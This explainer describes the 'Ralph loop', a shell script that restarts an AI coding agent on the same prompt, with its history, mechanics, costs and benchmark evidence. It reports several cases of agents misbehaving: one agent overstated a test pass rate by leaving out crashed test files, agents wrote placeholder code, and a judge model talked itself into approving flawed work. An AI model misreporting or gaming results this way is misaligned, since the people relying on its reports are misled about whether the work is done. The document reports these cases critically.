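# The Ralph Wiggum loop: running a coding agent endlessly on one prompt

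## What the Ralph Wiggum loop is and where it came from

The Ralph Wiggum loop, or Ralph loop, is a way of making an AI system write software for hours or days without anyone typing to it. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published it in July 2025. In its simplest form it is a single line that a programmer enters in a terminal, which Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives as:

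`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This is a command for Bash, which is a shell, a program that reads typed commands and runs other programs. Bash repeats whatever stands between `do` and `done` as long as the condition after `while` holds. Here the condition is a colon, a Bash command that does nothing and always succeeds, so the loop continues until a person stops it, usually by pressing Ctrl+C. `cat PROMPT.md` prints a text file that holds the instructions. The vertical bar, called a pipe, passes that text to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. Claude Code works on the instructions and exits, and Bash starts it again with the same file.

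The line is more of a sketch than a command to paste. *Getting Started With Ralph*, Pocock's beginner's guide from January 2026, shows that the command to start Claude Code is `claude`. The program in the line has also changed. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Horthy, 2026) quotes the July post with Amp, a rival tool from Sourcegraph, where it now has Claude Code. Huntley has since edited the post, which now carries a headline from January 2026, and this probably explains the difference. Huntley writes that the method works with any tool that doesn't cap usage.

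### A loop around a loop

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Amp, is a language model run by a program called the harness, which lets the model act on a computer. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Huntley says a basic harness is about 300 lines of code, with tools for reading, editing and searching files and for running shell commands.

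Every coding agent already contains a loop. Given a failing test, an agent might read the test, open the code being tested, change a line, run the test again and report that it passes. This inner loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) distinguishes it from a second loop outside the agent, which takes over when the agent would normally stop. This outer loop can continue the same session, start a new one or send the task to another machine. Ralph is the crudest kind of outer loop, because it starts the agent again without checking whether the work is finished. Each cycle, from reading the prompt file to the agent's exit, is called a pass.

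The loop restarts the agent instead of letting it carry on because the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is limited. Huntley compares the window to an array, a fixed-size block of computer memory. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the conversation each time, and every file read or command run makes it longer. Anthropic advertised a window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the models Huntley was using, and he estimated that about 170,000 were usable after the built-in instructions. He also says that output gets worse as the window fills. When it is nearly full, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary. Huntley likens the loss of detail to downloading and re-uploading a video a thousand times. If the summary leaves out the description of what the software should do, the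 model starts making things up.

A Ralph loop avoids this by starting every pass with an empty context window. The agent reads the prompt, then learns the state of the project from the files on disk, which include earlier passes' work. Huntley calls the technique "incredibly inefficient" because each pass has to reread the same background material, but he thinks the trade-off is worthwhile.

The script pipes the prompt file into the agent, and the agent's output goes to the screen. An error from one pass reaches the next only if the agent wrote it down in the project, or if the next pass runs the same test and hits the same error. Some press coverage got this backwards, including VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from 'The Simpsons' to the biggest name* (6 January 2026), which says Huntley piped the model's entire output, errors included, back into its next input. That would fill the context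 window with old failures, which Huntley was trying to avoid.

### The dates and the name

Huntley says the technique is older than its name. In the interview, he says that over Christmas 2024 he got Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 model to produce an audio library by repeating the same steps by hand in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In February 2025 he saw that the steps were mechanical enough to automate. He used the approach to rebuild features of commercial products, including the networking service Tailscale, from written descriptions. *Geoffrey Huntley*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, dates the insight to his time at the design company Canva, where he led work on developer productivity and noticed engineers repeatedly having the same conversations with their coding assistants.

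The February date comes mostly from Huntley's recollection. His interviewer, Andrew Zigler, remembers following the cloning experiments as Huntley wrote about them. That is decent evidence for the experiments, but it doesn't show that the one-line loop existed yet.

The first time Huntley showed the loop to other people is better documented, because two of those present have described it. Both say that he arrived two hours late to a meetup in San Francisco, spoke last, and left a group of about 15 people talking long afterwards about what it meant for their profession. They are clearly describing the same evening, but Huntley puts it in July, while Dex Horthy, a software founder who was there, gives 19 June 2025. Horthy's date is more reliable because it is a specific day in a written chronology, whereas Huntley was speaking off the cuff half a year later. The July post also refers to teaching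 people about Ralph in San Francisco as something that had already happened.

Press reports give a third date, May 2025. VentureBeat starts the story in "roughly May 2025", and Sawers (2026), in *Unpacking the 'unpossible' AI coding logic of Ralph Wiggum*, says that Huntley first described the technique that month. Neither gives a source, and Sawers wrote three weeks after VentureBeat, so the two reports may not be independent. Huntley may have begun the programming language he built with the loop around May, since Horthy recalls him talking about it in depth at the June meetup. But neither Huntley's nor Horthy's account supports May as the date of the discovery or the publication. The best-supported sequence is discovery in February, the meetup on 19 June and the blog post in July.

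The name dates from the meetup, when Huntley expected word of the technique to get out and decided it needed a name. Ralph Wiggum is the dim-witted, blissfully unaware schoolboy in the animated series *The Simpsons*, and Huntley thought the loop was likewise "kind of dumb", rather lovable and unable to give up. "To ralph" is also slang for vomiting, and Huntley says the February discovery made him feel sick because he was building software while he slept and could see what that would do to programmers' jobs.

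### What Huntley's posts argue

The July 2025 post sets out the method and argues mainly for simplicity. Many people in San Francisco were then trying to build systems of several agents that communicated with each other. Huntley compared these to microservices, a design that splits one application into many small communicating programs, and predicted that microservices with unpredictable parts would be a "red hot mess". He proposed a single process that works in a single repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) and does one task per pass, chosen by the agent. Most of the post explains how to keep the agent from going wrong, using written specifications, a to-do list on disk, automatic checks that reject bad code, and a prompt that the operator keeps adjusting as new kinds of mistakes appear.

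In the post, Huntley writes that Ralph could replace most outsourcing for greenfield projects (software started from nothing). Readers who know the technique by reputation will mostly have heard this claim, but he also limits it. He writes that he would never use Ralph on an existing code base, that users should expect to get about 90% of the way, and that none of it works without a senior engineer in charge.

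The second post, *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, demonstrates the loop with CURSED, a programming language modelled on Google's Go but with keywords from Gen Z slang. For example, `slay` declares a function and `damn` returns a value from it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) linked to the post on 9 September 2025. Huntley had never written a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and had always wanted to. He writes that he doesn't really know why he made CURSED beyond that. In the July post he had been more definite, saying it should prove that AI can build a new programming language and then write programs in it, even though the language appears nowhere in the model's training data. This is a reasonable test but a weaker one than it first appears, because the original request was for Go with the words swapped, and models' training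 data contains a great deal of Go. More broadly, Huntley contends that skilled operators can fix whatever is still wrong with CURSED by running more loops.

By January 2026, Huntley was describing looping as a way to approach all software work. In *everything is a ralph loop*, he writes that engineers used to build programs brick by brick and should now program the loop that builds them, throwing the result back "on the wheel" like clay when something is off. He applies the method to copying existing products and checking whole systems for faults, and he announces Loom, a project meant to let software improve itself. He also declares software development dead, though not software engineering.

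In the post, Huntley also stretches the term "ralphing" to include running the steps by hand, or pausing the loop after every task to look at the result. That's sensible advice, and he stresses that the learning comes from watching the loop. But it means that someone who reports success with Ralph in 2026 may have left an agent alone overnight or may have supervised every step.

### From a Bash script to "loop engineering"

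The technique stayed a niche interest for about five months. Horthy sent the July post to everyone he knew, and in August he co-wrote a report on a hackathon where his team had left loops running overnight. The report prompted a discussion on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. Wider attention came in the last weeks of 2025, which Huntley attributes to people having time off over Christmas to play with the models, not to a sudden improvement in the models. By then Anthropic had released its own version, a plugin for Claude Code, and VentureBeat's article followed in the first week of January. Someone also launched a $RALPH cryptocurrency token, which Huntley says he did not create.

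Neither Huntley nor Horthy much liked the plugin. It sends the prompt back into the same session, and Horthy thought this missed the point of the technique, which was to give small pieces of work separate context windows. Huntley mentioned 10,000 installations in January 2026, and by early December Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the plugin's official page, showed 196,527. Installations don't measure regular use, but the number suggests that many people know Ralph mainly through the plugin, even though Ralph's inventor warned them about it.

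In mid-2026 discussion shifted to loops in general. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, said that he no longer prompted Claude himself because he had loops that did it. "My job is to write loops," he said. According to the blog Rentier Digital, he made the remark on stage at an event in early June, a few days before Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, posted much the same advice. On 7 June, *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) discussed both remarks and defined loop engineering as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. Andrew Ng's letter *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* called the phrase a "hot buzzphrase", and it was still in use in November, when Osmani (2026) returned to it in *Practical Loop Engineering*.

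It is hard to say how much of this descends from Ralph. Osmani's first essay mentions neither Huntley nor Ralph, and Ronacher writes that people had been building outer loops since the early days of Claude Code. Still, Osmani's loops strongly resemble Ralph. They also keep their memory in files because the model retains nothing between runs. They add schedules, separate working copies for parallel agents, connections to other tools and a second agent to check the first. He notes that a year earlier, anyone who wanted this had to write and maintain a lot of Bash, whereas Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now ship the parts. Ralph was probably the best-known example of those Bash scripts, though that doesn't mean it started the trend.

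### Who the witnesses work for

Much of the known early history comes from Huntley and Horthy, who have both had money or career at stake. After Canva, Huntley worked on Amp at Sourcegraph. The script Horthy quotes runs Amp, and Willison concluded from the commit records that Huntley had built most of CURSED using Claude through Amp. The job seems to have overlapped with the first two posts, since Huntley recalls tuning a harness in a San Francisco office when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By January 2026 he spoke of Sourcegraph in the past tense. Amp has since become a separate company, according to *Quinn Slack*, AI Engineer's profile of Amp's chief executive. Huntley now says his main focus is Latent Patterns, a platform that teaches developers how AI models and agents work. His website describes him as the creator of the Ralph loop, and he gains from the technique's fame even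 though the script is free.

Horthy founded HumanLayer, which sold a workspace where engineering teams could review what their coding agents had planned and changed. AI Engineer's *AI coding tools and agent collaboration* lists a free tier for teams of up to three and paid plans above that. His history of Ralph ends with what he calls a "shameless plug" for one of the company's products. The agent company Factory announced on 4 November 2026 that it was buying HumanLayer, and AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy* now lists him on Factory's technical staff. His business benefited both from enthusiasm for coding agents and from the view that people need to check what agents produce, so his complaints about unattended loops deserve as much skepticism as his praise.

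None of this gives much reason to doubt the dates, because neither man had anything to gain from them. It matters more for claims about how well the loop works and how little it costs. Anthropic also stands to gain, because it sells the model usage that loops consume in bulk, so Cherny's remark about his job calls for the same caution.

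## How one pass works, and how the loop restarts and stops

Huntley published the prompt that built CURSED at the end of the July post, along with a second prompt for planning. The first prompt has a few numbered steps followed by a long list of rules, which grew as Huntley watched the agent make mistakes. The rules are numbered with increasingly long strings of nines, such as 999 and 9999, presumably to make the model treat them as more important.

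### One pass of the CURSED build

Every pass starts with the agent reading the same material. It first reads the specifications, a folder of files that describe what the language and its compiler must do, and then the plan file, `fix_plan.md`, a to-do list sorted by priority. The agent also writes the specifications. Before any code exists, Huntley discusses the requirements with it at length and then asks it to write them up, one specification per file.

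Then the agent picks the most important item on the list. Suppose it picks a missing function for splitting text (the function is made up, but the steps come from the prompt). It first searches the code to check that the function is missing. It writes the function and tests for it, then runs only those tests. Once they pass, it updates the plan file and commits the change, which saves a snapshot of the project with a note of what changed. If the whole project builds and tests without errors, the agent also adds a version number. It adds any bugs it noticed to the plan file, and anything it learned about building the project to `AGENT.md`, a short file of instructions for later passes. Then it exits, and Bash starts the next pass.

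Because the next pass starts with only what is on disk, Huntley has the agent write beside each test why it exists. When a later pass breaks the test, the agent can use that note to help decide whether to repair the code or delete the test.

Huntley insists on one item per pass, because the less the agent takes on, the less fills its context window. In the interview he adds that Anthropic's Opus model is "a little bit forgetful" and may drop a goal if it has several. He allows the limit to loosen as a project matures, and tells users to go back to one item when the work starts going wrong. The example prompt in his July post asks for the ten most important things, and Horthy thinks it came from late in the language's development, since it deals with the standard library (the ready-made functions that come with a language).

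Searching and reading fill the window quickly, so the main agent hands that work to subagents, helper agents that have their own context windows and report back a short result. The prompt allows up to 500 of them for most operations but only one for building and testing. Huntley says that hundreds of subagents running the build at once would produce bad "backpressure", his word for any automatic check that rejects bad work. He doesn't say why, but they would compete for the same processor, and each might get errors from files that others were still editing.

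Backpressure can come from a compiler, tests, a type checker or a security scanner. These checks catch a lot of bad code without a person, though code that passes them can still be wrong. They need to be fast, because each pass waits for them. Huntley chose Rust for the compiler because its type system is strict, even though builds are slow and each change takes more attempts. He considers a separate type checker essential in languages that don't check types before a program runs.

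The plan file tends to become outdated or run out of tasks, and Huntley has deleted it several times. To get a new one, he runs the loop with the planning prompt. This prompt instructs the agent to use up to 500 subagents to compare the source code with the specifications, look for placeholder code, and write a new prioritised list. It also includes a warning that the existing plan may be wrong. Huntley then switches back to the building prompt.

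### The case for starting fresh

Restarting the agent for each task keeps its context from accumulating across tasks. As an invented example, suppose the specifications take up 40,000 tokens and each task adds 25,000 tokens of files, edits and test results. A fresh pass peaks at 65,000 tokens, however many passes came before it. One continuous session would reach 165,000 tokens after the fifth task and exceed Huntley's budget of 170,000 during the sixth, so the harness would have to compact the conversation. Huntley says extra tools and standing instructions can cut the usable window to about 120,000 tokens, which the same session would exceed during its fourth task.

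The drawback is that each fresh pass rereads the specifications. Six passes load 240,000 tokens of them, whereas the continuous session loads 40,000 once. But the harness resends the whole conversation with every request, so late in the fifth task each request in the continuous session carries about 165,000 tokens, compared with at most 65,000 in a fresh pass. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, so the continuous session's bill doesn't rise in proportion to those tokens, but Ralph is still less wasteful than the specification totals alone suggest.

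### Do current models still need it?

Huntley says research has proved that a "dumb zone" exists, and he puts its start at 60 or 70% of the context window. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) gives the more common figure of 40%, which it calls a rule of thumb that depends on the model and the task. In the illustration, the continuous session would cross 40% of a 200,000-token window during its second task. The same paper cites a benchmark of long software tasks on which one strong model's score fell from 29% to 3% as the context grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. This supports Huntley's premise for at least some models.

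A more recent paper, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), instead concludes that agents fail more on longer tasks because of the number of dependent steps, and that limiting the context makes this worse. It compared agents on tasks of increasing length with their natural context, a compressed one and one padded with extra text. Each doubling in the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the natural context, 33% with the padded one and 50% with the compressed one. Padding lowered success at every length but didn't make the decline steeper.

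This is a problem for Huntley's explanation, but less of one for the loop itself. A Ralph pass is supposed to end when a task is finished, with a commit and a note in the plan, whereas compression removes material the agent may still need. If long chains of steps cause the trouble, short tasks that end with a test could still help, though not for the reason Huntley gives.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what a new pass has to work with. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted each one, and had a model shrink the conversation to about a tenth of its length. Working from the summary, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. So compaction still loses information, at least when it is this aggressive.

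On the coding tasks, the agent was also tested with no history, only the partly changed files. It finished between 58% and 72% of the tasks, depending on how far the work had got. Adding a summary didn't help early in a task, but raised the completion rate by about 14 percentage points at the halfway and three-quarter marks. The files evidently contain much of what the agent needs, but a record of decisions and dead ends also helps. A good plan file could hold that record. The tasks were short, averaging under 9,000 tokens, and the interruptions came mid-task, when a Ralph loop is meant to avoid restarting.

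In a 2026 post about harnesses for long-running apps, an Anthropic engineer recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early when it thought its context window was nearly full, a behaviour the post calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop this, so the harness had to restart the agent with a clean window and a written handoff. The behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the restarts and ran one continuous session with automatic compaction.

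*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of loop on large programming tasks. Ralph solved 7.84%, Claude Code's goal mode 17.65%, Codex's goal mode 20.59%, and Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which divide work among many agents, 24.11%. The loops ran on different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the run labels show Ralph on Opus 4.7 and Claude Code's goal mode on the older Opus 4.6, so an older model can't explain why Ralph solved fewer tasks than Claude Code's goal mode.

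In their main experiment, though, Li and colleagues also ran the agent again in a fresh session on the files it had left behind. This raised the score of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code from 16.96% to 25.00%, the best result in the study, and improved nearly every other combination of model and harness. This procedure is close to a Ralph loop. The extra rounds gave the agent more working time as well as a clean context window, so the gain can't all be due to the restart, and it's unclear why the run labelled Ralph did so much worse.

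On this evidence, current models probably don't need a restart after every task. Restarting is still reasonable when the work doesn't fit in one context window, provided the agent leaves good notes. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) likewise recommends a continuous session for work that fits in one window and a Ralph loop for longer jobs.

### What goes wrong, and Huntley's remedies

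Huntley calls duplicate code Ralph's Achilles' heel. The agent searches for a function with a text-search program, misses it because of how it worded the search, concludes that the function doesn't exist, and writes it again. To prevent this, Huntley instructs the agent to search before making changes and not to assume that anything is missing. If he wakes up to several versions of the same thing, he adjusts that instruction.

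Another common problem is that the agent may write placeholder code, which compiles but does nothing useful, instead of a working feature. Huntley thinks this happens because training rewards models for code that compiles. He also saw Sonnet 4 cut corners this way when it detected that it was running out of context. The CURSED prompt therefore has a rule in capital letters that demands full implementations and ends with "DO IT OR I WILL YELL AT YOU". He admits that the agent may ignore this rule early on, in which case he runs more passes to find the placeholders and add them to the plan. Huntley later found that yelling in the prompt made GPT-5 timid, and he says that the tricks he used for CURSED no longer apply.

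Errors in the specifications are harder to catch. A month into the project, Huntley noticed that his specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits source code into words and symbols, defined one keyword twice for opposite purposes. The loop had wasted a lot of time on it. Tests offer little protection because the agent writes them from the same faulty specification. Huntley corrects such errors in the specification, and the printed prompt also includes an instruction for the agent to fix inconsistencies it finds there. This is convenient, but it lets the agent change its own requirements.

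Sometimes Huntley wakes up to a project that doesn't compile and that the loop can't repair. This can happen despite the checks because the prompt tells the agent to test the part it has just changed, and a change can break something elsewhere. He then either writes new prompts to rescue the work or runs `git reset --hard`, which discards everything since the last commit, and restarts the loop. Once, compiler errors filled Claude's context window, so he gave the error file to Google's Gemini, asked it for a repair plan, and fed the plan to the loop.

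### Anthropic's plugin

Anthropic's plugin replaces the Bash loop with a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs when the agent tries to finish. According to its README, *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, the user types one command with a task, a limit on the number of passes and a completion promise. The promise is a phrase, such as "DONE", that the agent must print when the work is complete. If the agent tries to stop without printing it, the hook blocks the exit and sends the same prompt again. The files and the project's history carry over between passes, as in the original loop, but with the plugin the conversation does too.

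Horthy complained that the plugin misses the point of Ralph because its passes share a context window. A long job therefore grows like the continuous session in the illustration and eventually needs compaction. Horthy also ran into practical problems in December 2025. The plugin failed unless he switched off Claude Code's permission checks, and deleting its state file before stopping the loop broke Claude Code in that project until he disabled the plugin. Those were faults of an early version and don't affect the argument about context.

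With the plugin, the agent remembers what it has already tried, which the *CompAct-Bench* results suggest is useful, and it doesn't have to reread the specifications on every pass. The plugin is also easier to start and cancel than a home-made script. But the two stopping rules don't require it. Pocock's short Bash script starts a fresh agent on each pass, stops after a set number of passes, and ends early if the agent prints a completion phrase.

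### Knowing when to stop

Huntley's one-line loop keeps running even when the plan file is empty. If it runs too long, the software gains features that nobody asked for, which Huntley calls "overbaking". Horthy remembers that Huntley's example at the June 2025 meetup was support for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Huntley writes that such unplanned behaviours "are sometimes quite nice!"

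The planning prompt may be part of the cause. It tells the agent to consider which standard library modules are missing and to write specifications for them, so the agent can always find more to build. Similarly, in the Anthropic engineer's web design experiments, where a second agent criticised each version, the designs tended to get more complicated each round. The engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Horthy now runs such a loop once a night on existing code and merges one small change in the morning.

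The plugin's completion promise is a weak stopping rule because the agent that did the work decides when to print it. The plugin checks only for an exact phrase, so it can't distinguish a finished task from a stuck agent. The README advises users to rely mainly on the pass limit, which is off by default.

Later tools separate doing the work from judging whether it is finished. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), who reviewed practitioners' writing on loop engineering, report that Claude Code added `/loop`, which repeats a prompt at intervals, in March 2026, Codex added goals with checkable conditions in April, and Claude Code added `/goal` in May. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that `/goal` also uses a stop hook, but has a second, smaller model judge whether the user's condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it isn't yet met, the agent continues with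 the model's reason as guidance. Claude Code also halts the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a similar check in another harness, OpenHands, where a model judges each finished run and either prompts the agent again or stops.

A separate judge should be harder to satisfy than the agent itself, but its approval isn't the same as passing a test. The `/goal` judge can't run commands or open files, so it has only the conversation to go on. If the agent never ran the tests, the judge has to notice that they're missing. The Anthropic engineer found that even a judge able to click through the finished app would identify real problems and then reason its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer had to adjust it several times before it was strict enough. `/goal` improves on the plugin's stopping rule, but it stays in one session,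 so Horthy's objection still applies.

In a July 2026 paper, Macedo argues that a loop should also record why it stopped. He lists five end states: success, no-op (nothing to do), blocked, stalled and exhausted (out of budget). An error or an empty budget must never count as success. Macedo classified 50 published loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that 74% named their end states. People wrote these loops for others to copy, so the figure may not reflect what they run themselves.

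`/goal` still falls short of this standard. To limit a run, Anthropic tells users to add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. A run that reaches its twentieth turn without finishing the task would then seem to satisfy the condition, so Claude Code would record the goal as achieved.

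## What people built, what it cost and how good it was

The best-known product of the loop is CURSED, a programming language that Huntley released as version 0.0.1 on 9 September 2025. By then the agent had written the compiler in three languages, first C, then Rust, then Zig. CURSED can run a program directly or compile it into a standalone program for macOS, Linux or Windows. The source code is public, and on the day of the release Willison called it a substantial project, with 1,198 commits.

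### How finished CURSED is

The test suite includes at least 17 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. That is good evidence that CURSED handles short programs, such as one that searches a sorted list, but weak evidence that it handles longer ones. The sample program in Huntley's launch post uses `struct` and `null`, although the keyword list above it replaces `struct` with `squad` and `nil` with `nah`. The compiler may accept both forms.

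Huntley acknowledged that the language was unfinished. In July he called the repository "full of garbage", meaning leftover temporary files and compiled programs, and said he expected significant gaps. At the launch he listed half-completed extensions for three code editors and a set of "really wild and incomplete" standard library packages.

Work seems to have slowed soon afterwards. On 2 January 2026 the latest change was from 16 November, according to *the 💀 cursed programming language*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source projects. The repository had 515 stars (bookmarks from other users), and its size, 434 MB, suggests that some of the clutter was still there. The entry dates the repository to 26 March 2025, more than five months before the launch, so the project may be older than the three months of looping Huntley describes.

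Huntley's planning prompt named a CURSED compiler written in CURSED itself as the ultimate goal. Language designers often try to write a language's compiler in the language itself, which shows that it can support a large program. CURSED probably had no such compiler at its launch, although Horthy writes that it did. The launch post describes it as work still to be done, and the README copied in Neward's research notes, last modified in June 2026, lists it as a future stage. Huntley had also joked that CURSED would succeed if it came out as the most loved or most hated language in Stack Overflow's annual survey of developers.

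Huntley put the cost at about $5,000 for one compiler and $14,000 for all three. heise's *Beast instead of for-loop* repeats both figures, but they come from Huntley alone and exclude the time he spent watching the agent and correcting its prompt.

### Six repositories overnight

RepoMirror was the August 2025 hackathon project that Horthy helped write up. The hackathon, held at the startup investor Y Combinator, rewarded teams for using the sponsors' products, but Horthy's team decided to copy the products instead. *repomirror* (yonom, dexhorthy and colleagues) lists four builders. They worked until two in the morning setting up servers, started a loop on each and went to bed.

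According to the team's report, quoted by a reader in the Hacker News thread *We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025), the agents made about 1,100 commits and cost a little under $800 in model time, or roughly $10.50 an hour per agent. That is about 76 agent-hours, with 14 commits per agent-hour at about 73 cents each.

The hourly rate is less certain than it looks. In the 2026 podcast *Dex Horthy on Ralph, RPI, and escaping the "Dumb Zone"*, Horthy recalled six servers running for six to eight hours, a bill of $600 to $700, and a rate of $10.40 to $11 an hour. However, those running times and bills give $12.50 to $19.40 per server per hour. The written figures are also hard to fit into one night, because 76 agent-hours on six servers would take nearly 13 hours and the team was still setting up at two in the morning. Perhaps some loops ran into the next day, or the $800 included other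 runs. I would trust the written total more than Horthy's memory, but treat the hourly rate as a rough estimate.

A commit is a poor measure of output because it only records that something changed. *RepoMirror* (2026), a set of notes on the project, reports that the agents committed after every file they modified. After finishing a port, most of them kept writing extra tests or updating their to-do lists, which could add more commits. One agent shut down its own process after detecting that it was stuck in an endless loop. By the same calculation, a CURSED commit cost nearly $12, about 16 times as much as a RepoMirror commit, but the difference doesn't show which project got better code. Code can also pass a review and still not work. Insight Tech APAC (2026), a consultancy testing coding agents, found that its automated review had merged code that passed only 12 of 38 unit tests.

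Readers can inspect the ports. *simonsays*, a README for the team's tool, links to seven projects, so at least one probably came after the first night. Three are translations of existing code: Browser Use, a browser automation library, from Python to TypeScript; Vercel's AI SDK from TypeScript to Python; and the interface library assistant-ui from React to Vue. Two others, versions of Convex and Dedalus, started from those products' documentation.

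ThakiCloud's *Revolutionary Experiment*, an enthusiastic summary of the team's report, says the Browser Use port worked almost perfectly by morning, but also mentions unfinished browser demos. The Python version of the AI SDK gained connections to two web frameworks that the original didn't have. Horthy says the loop gets a port about 90% of the way, and a Hacker News commenter who had done similar ports without a loop thought 80 to 90% sounded right. These are impressions, and they don't show how long the remaining work will take.

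### Horthy's less successful trials

Horthy also published two less favorable results. In August 2025 he wrote half a page about a productivity app he wanted, had one loop turn it into specifications and had another build the app. He didn't really read the specifications and didn't read the code. The app "sucked", and when he went back to the specifications, they were far from what he wanted. He concluded that Ralph is a bad fit for someone still working out what to build.

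The other trial was more careful. After an engineer complained about messy code in a React web interface, Horthy spent half an hour writing coding standards with Claude and another half hour improving them with the engineer, then ran a loop to make the code follow them. Six hours later the agent reported that it had finished. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but the team never merged it because it conflicted with changes other people had made to the same code in the meantime. Horthy suggests rerunning the loop on the newer code, since the agent's work is cheap. That avoids resolving conflicts, but someone has to review the changes again.

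Reviewing the loop's output may be a bigger constraint than running it. On 1 January 2026 Horthy and Huntley ran the original loop and Anthropic's plugin side by side on a live stream to build a tool that Horthy wanted. When Horthy wrote about it days later, he hadn't yet checked whether either version solved his problem.

### The $297 contract and the copied products

The most striking claim about Ralph is that an engineer delivered a $50,000 contract for $297. The claim comes from Huntley, whose July 2025 post describes teaching an engineer in San Francisco who used the loop on their next contract and got the "wildest ROI" (return on investment). PC Gamer's *'Slay, bestie' just some of the Gen Z slang* repeats both dollar figures and attributes the job to one of Huntley's engineering friends. Neither account names the engineer, the client or the software, so outsiders cannot inspect the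 work.

The $297 is believable as a bill for model use, since it would pay for about 28 agent-hours at RepoMirror's rate. The comparison with $50,000 is weak because a client who pays that much is also paying for someone to understand the problem, check the result and take responsibility if it fails, and the engineer still had to do those things.

Huntley's copies of commercial products are similarly hard to judge. He has a model turn an existing product into written specifications, discards the original material and runs the loop on the specifications. On Hacker News he said that this can clone things, though "not 100%", and that it beats hiring people. Horthy remembers people at the June 2025 meetup discussing how easily someone could copy 80 to 90% of an online service. The percentage of features copied doesn't show whether the copy is reliable or secure, or whether a customer would switch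 to it.

Better evidence on copying software comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model must recreate one of 25 programs without seeing its source code, and the copy must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never saw. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Stronger models have come out since. The result makes Huntley's general claim plausible for well-defined programs, but it doesn't test his loop or his particular clones.

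### Judging the work with other people's tests

Some of the most convincing results come from projects that already had a large test suite. In December 2025 Willison had an agent translate an HTML5 parser from Python to JavaScript. Such a parser turns the text of a web page into a structure that a program can use. Buytaert recounts in *Software as clay on the wheel* that Willison gave GPT-5.2 a handful of prompts in Codex, then decorated a Christmas tree and watched a film. After four and a half hours the parser passed more than 9,200 of the official tests. The agent hadn't written those tests, so it couldn't have built its own misunderstandings into them.

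In *Building a browser API in one shot*, Lawson (2026) ran a similar test with a real Ralph loop, which, unlike Willison's run, restarts the agent for each task. He used Pocock's script to build IndexedDB, the database that browsers provide to websites, and gave the agent the official specification and the tests that browser makers share. He asked for at least 90% of the tests to pass, and the agent reported that 95% did (1,208 out of 1,272).

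Lawson then checked the figure. Nine test files had crashed, and the agent had left them out of the total. Counting their tests as failures brought the score down to 92%. He also ran the code against a stricter selection of tests from fake-indexeddb, an existing implementation that he had worked on. The new code scored 77.4% on these, against 82.8% for fake-indexeddb, which is about ten years old and has 15 contributors. The new code also took two and a half times as long to run the tests, partly because it saves data to disk, while fake-indexeddb keeps everything in memory.

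Lawson's project is probably the best single piece of evidence for the loop. He knew the subject, published the prompt and the code, and had no reason to overpraise a program that competed with his own work. He estimated that the run used about $7 of a monthly subscription. The job suited the loop unusually well, though, because it came with a precise specification and more than a thousand ready-made tests, which few companies have for what they want to build. The model had also probably seen fake-indexeddb in its training data, and Lawson had to restart the loop by hand when Claude Code crashed.

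In *Loop Engineering with Super Mario and Twelve AI Coding Agents*, Steyer (2026) tried a more ordinary task. He gave twelve agents the same small Super Mario clone and asked each to add a Koopa Troopa, an enemy that hides in its shell, and to make Mario bounce when he lands on an enemy. Each agent ran in a version of the Ralph loop with separate stages for planning, writing, reviewing and merging. Steyer read every change, ran the tests and played the game. He gave agents whose code had bugs one more run to fix them.

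All twelve agents ended up with a working enemy, four of them on the first attempt, but eleven at first picked the wrong images from the game's picture file, and one game had a fish walking along the level. Many of the enemies also moved backwards, which none of the automated tests caught. Steyer traced this to his own instructions, in which he told the agents to copy an existing enemy that is symmetrical and never needs to turn around. He did specify that holding down the jump key must not cause repeated jumps, and eleven of the twelve got that right.

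Steyer also tried to improve the code of one of the weaker agents by adding rules about how to structure it. A second model, which graded the code without being told which agent wrote it, gave scores of 4 out of 5, up from 2. The estimated cost rose from $2.26 to $4.09. The rules didn't mention tests, and the share of new code covered by tests fell from 38% to 31%. Steyer stresses that he ran each agent only once on one project, so his ranking of the models means little. The mistakes are more informative because so many agents made the same ones.

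*Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2026) reports the most formal experiment, which tested the loop on battery design rather than software. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to design a 400-volt battery pack with as much capacity as possible. The pack had to fit in a box of fixed size, hold at least 50 ampere-hours and stay at or below 60°C. A program checked each design and sent back the results, and the agent had up to 30 attempts. The researchers ran three systems 30 times each.

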